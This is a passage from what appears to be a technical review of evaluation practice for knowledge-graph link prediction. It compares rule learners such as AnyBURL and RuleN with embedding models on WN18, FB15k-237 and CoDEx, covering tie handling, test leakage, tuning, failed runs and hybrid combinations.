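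| Place given to tied candidates | Carl is one of the four | Carl has a score of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.00 | .200 |
| Random order, on average | .52 | .005 |
| Middle | .40 | .002 |
| Worst | .25 | .001 |

The rule learner found the same rules in every row, but its contribution from the first case varies by a factor of four. An embedding-based model rarely gives two entities exactly the same score, so the convention for handling ties hardly affects it.

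Giving tied candidates the best place is clearly wrong, since a model that gave every entity a score of zero would then have a perfect MRR. The other conventions are all in use. In 2018, Meilicke and colleagues placed unranked answers in the middle of the list of all entities. Anil and colleagues put unsupported candidates in random order. Méroué and colleagues gave every tied candidate the worst place.

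For answers with a score of zero, these three conventions give nearly the same MRR, because one over a large rank is close to zero. Ties near the top affect MRR far more. If three questions in ten looked like the first case in the table, switching from random order to the worst place would lower the MRR by .08. AnyBURL breaks many ties by comparing second-best rules, so it probably has fewer ties near the top.

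### Test facts that give away the answer

Suppose a graph states both that Ann is the parent of Bob and that Bob is the child of Ann. If the first fact is in the training set and the second is in the test set, a model only has to learn that the two relations are inverses to predict the second. Such questions make up most of the test sets of WN18 (the forerunner of WN18RR) and FB15k, two of the oldest benchmarks for link prediction.

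Meilicke and colleagues measured this in 2018 by labelling each test question with the type of the most confident rule that gave the right answer. They used RuleN to learn rules with bodies of one or two facts, and kept those with a confidence of at least .5. In WN18, 72.5% of the questions were of the parent-and-child type, in which one relation mirrors another, and 21.4% needed only the symmetry of a relation. A published model that only looks up reversed relations had a Hits@10 of .964 on WN18, slightly higher than RuleN's .958.

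FB15k has more variety. The table gives Hits@1 for each type of question, with its share of the test set.

| Best rule for the question | Share | RuleN | RESCAL | HolE | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two relations duplicate or mirror each other | 60% | .940 | .308 | .484 | .039 |
| The relation is symmetric | 7.2% | .992 | .126 | .046 | .000 |
| One relation implies another | 6.8% | .831 | .333 | .505 | .024 |
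| Path of two relations | 7.3% | .536 | .288 | .179 | .019 |
| No confident rule | 18.4% | .207 | .158 | .127 | .027 |

RuleN scores .772 overall, against .366 for HolE, the best of the three models that use one vector per entity. Most of that lead comes from relations that duplicate or mirror each other. On questions without a confident rule, the gap is much smaller, and TransE and RuleN both reach .48 on Hits@10.

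TransE's Hits@1 for symmetric relations is zero because it can represent them only with a shift close to zero. For a question about Ann's spouse, the entity closest to Ann's shifted vector is then Ann herself, and TransE ranked the person in the question first every time. The right answer was still usually in its top ten, with a Hits@10 of .852 on the same questions.

However, the sorting gives rule learners an advantage. A question counts as a path question only if a confident path rule has already produced its right answer. If the rule fails, the question goes into another class, so few of RuleN's mistakes fall in the classes named after rules and most fall in the last one. The table is good evidence that TransE and RESCAL failed on questions that a simple rule solves, but weaker evidence of how often each kind of model would be right on all questions to which such a rule applies.

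FB15k-237 was a response to the leak. Its makers removed relations that duplicate or mirror others, and every test fact whose two entities share a direct link in the training graph. The second step introduced a different bias. In an example from Meilicke and colleagues, the answer to who murdered John can't be his wife, brother or boss, because each has a direct link to him. The training graph may still contain many murders by relatives, so a model that correctly learns this pattern loses points for it. When Meilicke and colleagues stopped AMIE from using rules with one fact in the body, its Hits@10 on FB15k-237 rose by about 2%.

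Only 14% of the questions in FB15k-237 have a high-confidence rule, which is always a path of two relations. On these, RuleN has a Hits@1 of .487 and RESCAL has .342. On the other 86%, RESCAL is slightly ahead, .138 to .132. The average score for the dataset therefore depends mainly on questions for which no short rule is reliable.

Distance in the graph can also reveal the answers, as Shomer and colleagues showed with PageRank. On the inductive datasets, PageRank scored on average only 25–29% below the best trained model. Across 25 datasets, its Hits@10 correlated at .87 with how much closer the right answers were to the queried entity than the wrong ones. The full WN18RR has the same weakness, since PageRank scores .462 there. Shomer and colleagues tried to avoid the shortcut by drawing new Freebase graphs with different settings, but PageRank did badly only when the training graph was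 very small.

The shortcut can hide differences between models. On the old WordNet graphs, Neural-LP's average Hits@10 of .676 was close to NBFNet's .722. On the new graphs that Shomer and colleagues built, it fell to .264, about half of NBFNet's score there and well below PageRank's. Neural-LP usually follows paths of only two or three relations, while NBFNet's layers reach five or six, but this difference matters little when nearly all the right answers are close by.

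### Tuning and failed runs

RuleN's settings had little effect in the 2018 experiments. Raising its sample size from 50 to 1,000 increased its Hits@10 on FB15k only from .853 to .862, and the researchers chose the most thorough search that finished in reasonable time. Embedding-based models need much more careful tuning, because the choice of loss, negative examples and vector size can change the result greatly, and finding good values takes many training runs.

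Embedding models can score much higher when they are retrained with better settings, and Meilicke and colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 paper that this makes their 2018 findings partly unreliable. In 2018, the best Hits@10 on FB15k-237 was between .40 and .43. In 2020, Ruffinelli, Broscheit and Gemulla retrained old models with better settings, and their study and another large comparison reported .50 to .55. TransE's MRR rose from .216 in the 2018 paper to .312 in the 2021 one. The rule learners also improved, from .260 for RuleN to .332 for AnyBURL, but by less than RESCAL.

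Comparisons can also neglect the rule learners. Méroué and colleagues trained embedding-based models with the settings that Ruffinelli and colleagues had found, but ran AnyBURL and AMIE with the default settings of a software library. On FB15k-237 and CoDEx-S, a small graph from Wikidata, their scores for the embedding-based models that the 2021 paper also tested are within about .01 of that paper's scores. AnyBURL's MRR is much lower than in the 2021 paper, at .25 instead of .332 on FB15k-237 and .30 instead of .436 on CoDEx-S. The gap between AnyBURL and ComplEx on CoDEx-S grew from three points to sixteen. The default settings, the search time and the worst-place convention for ties could all have contributed, and the experiments do not separate their effects.

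Tuning also affects comparisons among vector models. Méroué and colleagues had settings for NBFNet on FB15k-237, where it was the best model with a score of .41, and reused them on CoDEx-S. There it scored .36 and ranked below six of the seven models with stored entity vectors. Part of this may be a real weakness of NBFNet on CoDEx-S, but nobody had tuned it for that graph.

Some training runs fail completely, and papers treat these failures differently. Of 20 Neural-LP runs on FB15k-237, nine did not reach a validation MRR of .05, and Méroué and colleagues left them out. The other eleven average .21. Including the failures would lower the average to between .12 and .14. Shomer and colleagues kept such runs, which is why their Neural-LP scores have very large spreads, such as 13.0 ± 17.9 on a graph from CoDEx.

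Even successful runs of the same model can get different questions right. Méroué and colleagues trained each model 20 times from different random starts, and the MRR of most models barely changed between runs. To measure how much the runs differed, they calculated the MRR of an oracle that picks, for each question, the run that ranked the right answer highest. On FB15k-237, the oracle over 20 RESCAL runs had an MRR of .52, while a single run had .36. For AnyBURL, the figures were .34 and .25.

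Part of that gain is luck, because the oracle uses the right answer to make its choice. If two people guess by flipping separate coins and are each right half the time, an oracle choosing between their guesses is right three quarters of the time. The result still matters for comparisons on single questions. If an embedding-based model solves a question that AnyBURL misses, another run of the embedding-based model might miss it too. Two runs of NBFNet differ about as much in which questions they get right as two different models with entity vectors do.

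### Comparing answers and combining them

Examining why two models rank the same candidates differently is better than comparing their averages. Meilicke and colleagues did this in 2021 with the same AnyBURL rules and well-tuned embeddings. In one test question, the models had to identify which place contains the city of Darwin. The expected answer was Australia, and the training graph includes the facts that Darwin is in the Northern Territory and that the Northern Territory is in Australia. AnyBURL ranked Australia first, while ComplEx ranked it seventh, behind the other Australian states, probably because those states' vectors resemble the Northern Territory's.

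Another question asked for an employer of the physicist Michael Fisher. He had studied at King's College and worked at Leiden University, and each fact supports a rule that predicts King's College with a confidence of only about 8%. AnyBURL uses the best rule and ranked King's College tenth. ComplEx ranked it 1.5 on average over six runs. When the researchers deleted both facts and retrained ComplEx, the college's average rank fell to 68, so the model had been using the same evidence as the rules and adding it up.

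These examples led to a simple combination, which takes AnyBURL's 100 best candidates for a question and ranks them by a weighted average of AnyBURL's confidence and the embedding-based model's score. The weight is chosen on the validation data, separately for each relation and for each end of the fact that can be missing. The table shows the MRR for two of the seven embedding-based models. HittER* is a simplified version of a transformer for link prediction.

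| Dataset | AnyBURL | ComplEx | HittER* | ComplEx with AnyBURL | HittER* with AnyBURL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | .332 | .347 | .361 | .363 | .374 |
| WN18RR | .497 | .475 | .469 | .506 | .503 |
| CoDEx-S | .436 | .465 | .453 | .467 | .468 |
| CoDEx-M | .316 | .337 | .339 | .349 | .359 |
| CoDEx-L | .314 | .294 | .322 | .329 | .340 |

AnyBURL has the highest score of the three single models on WN18RR and the lowest on three of the other datasets, so neither kind is better overall. The combination scores higher than both of its parts on every dataset. Part of the gain comes from the extra use of validation data, which AnyBURL alone doesn't use. On CoDEx-L, HittER* scores .322 alone, .331 in the combination with a fixed equal weight, and .340 with learned weights, so about half the gain doesn't depend on those data.

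Meilicke and colleagues also tried using AnyBURL only as a filter, which removes candidates outside its top 100 and leaves the embedding-based model's order unchanged. This alone raised the MRR of every model. They conclude that embedding-based models can't detect anything beyond what AnyBURL's rules can express, but the evidence doesn't show this. A list of 100 candidates, many included because of a weak rule with a constant, excludes few plausible answers. MRR can also rise when the filter removes some right answers, as long as it removes more wrong ones.

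On FB15k-237, a mix of 20 runs of varied neural models had an oracle MRR of .58, and a mix of 24 runs that included the rule learners AnyBURL and AMIE had the same. The rule learners therefore added nothing visible to what the neural models could already find. However, both rule learners ran with default settings, and AnyBURL performed much worse here than in 2021.

Many recent systems combine rules and embeddings in one model, which makes it even harder to tell how much each contributes. *A Comparative Analysis of Neurosymbolic Methods for Link Prediction* (Delplanque, Werner and colleagues, 2025) compares such methods on the same datasets with the same metrics. It also examines how much they benefit from different amounts of supplied knowledge, and what happens when some of it is wrong. A hybrid given correct rules by a person has an advantage over AnyBURL, which must find its own, so comparisons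 need to control what each system receives.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

The cases above suggest what an experiment would have to do before its scores could settle which kind of model does better:

- Train every model for the task it will face. NBFNet's zero on NoRA measured its loss function, and R5 would need a way of ranking entities before a test on FB15k-237 meant anything.
- Run all models on the same facts, and publish the list. The 210 facts missing from one version of WN18RR changed scores by more than many papers report as progress, and R5's ten worlds were harder than average for its competitors.
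- Rank all entities, or at least entities of a suitable type. With random candidates, NodePiece appeared far better than AnyBURL.
- Put ties in random order and report how much the MRR changes under the worst-place convention. A large change would show that a rule learner has found the right candidates but can't separate them.
- Give each model the same computing budget, including the time for choosing settings. RESCAL had too little tuning in 2018, and AnyBURL may have had too little in 2026.
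- Report all runs, with the failed ones. Leaving out nine of Neural-LP's 20 runs raised its average on FB15k-237 by at least half.
- Include baselines that can't reason, such as the type rules of Ott and colleagues, a lookup of reversed relations, and PageRank. If one of them comes close to the best model, the dataset can't distinguish models that have learned rules from models that haven't.
- Sort questions by criteria that don't depend on any competitor's success. Where the true rules are known, as in GraphLog, researchers can sort by the rules that imply the answer. In Freebase they could use the length of the shortest path between the two entities, which is the same whichever model answers.
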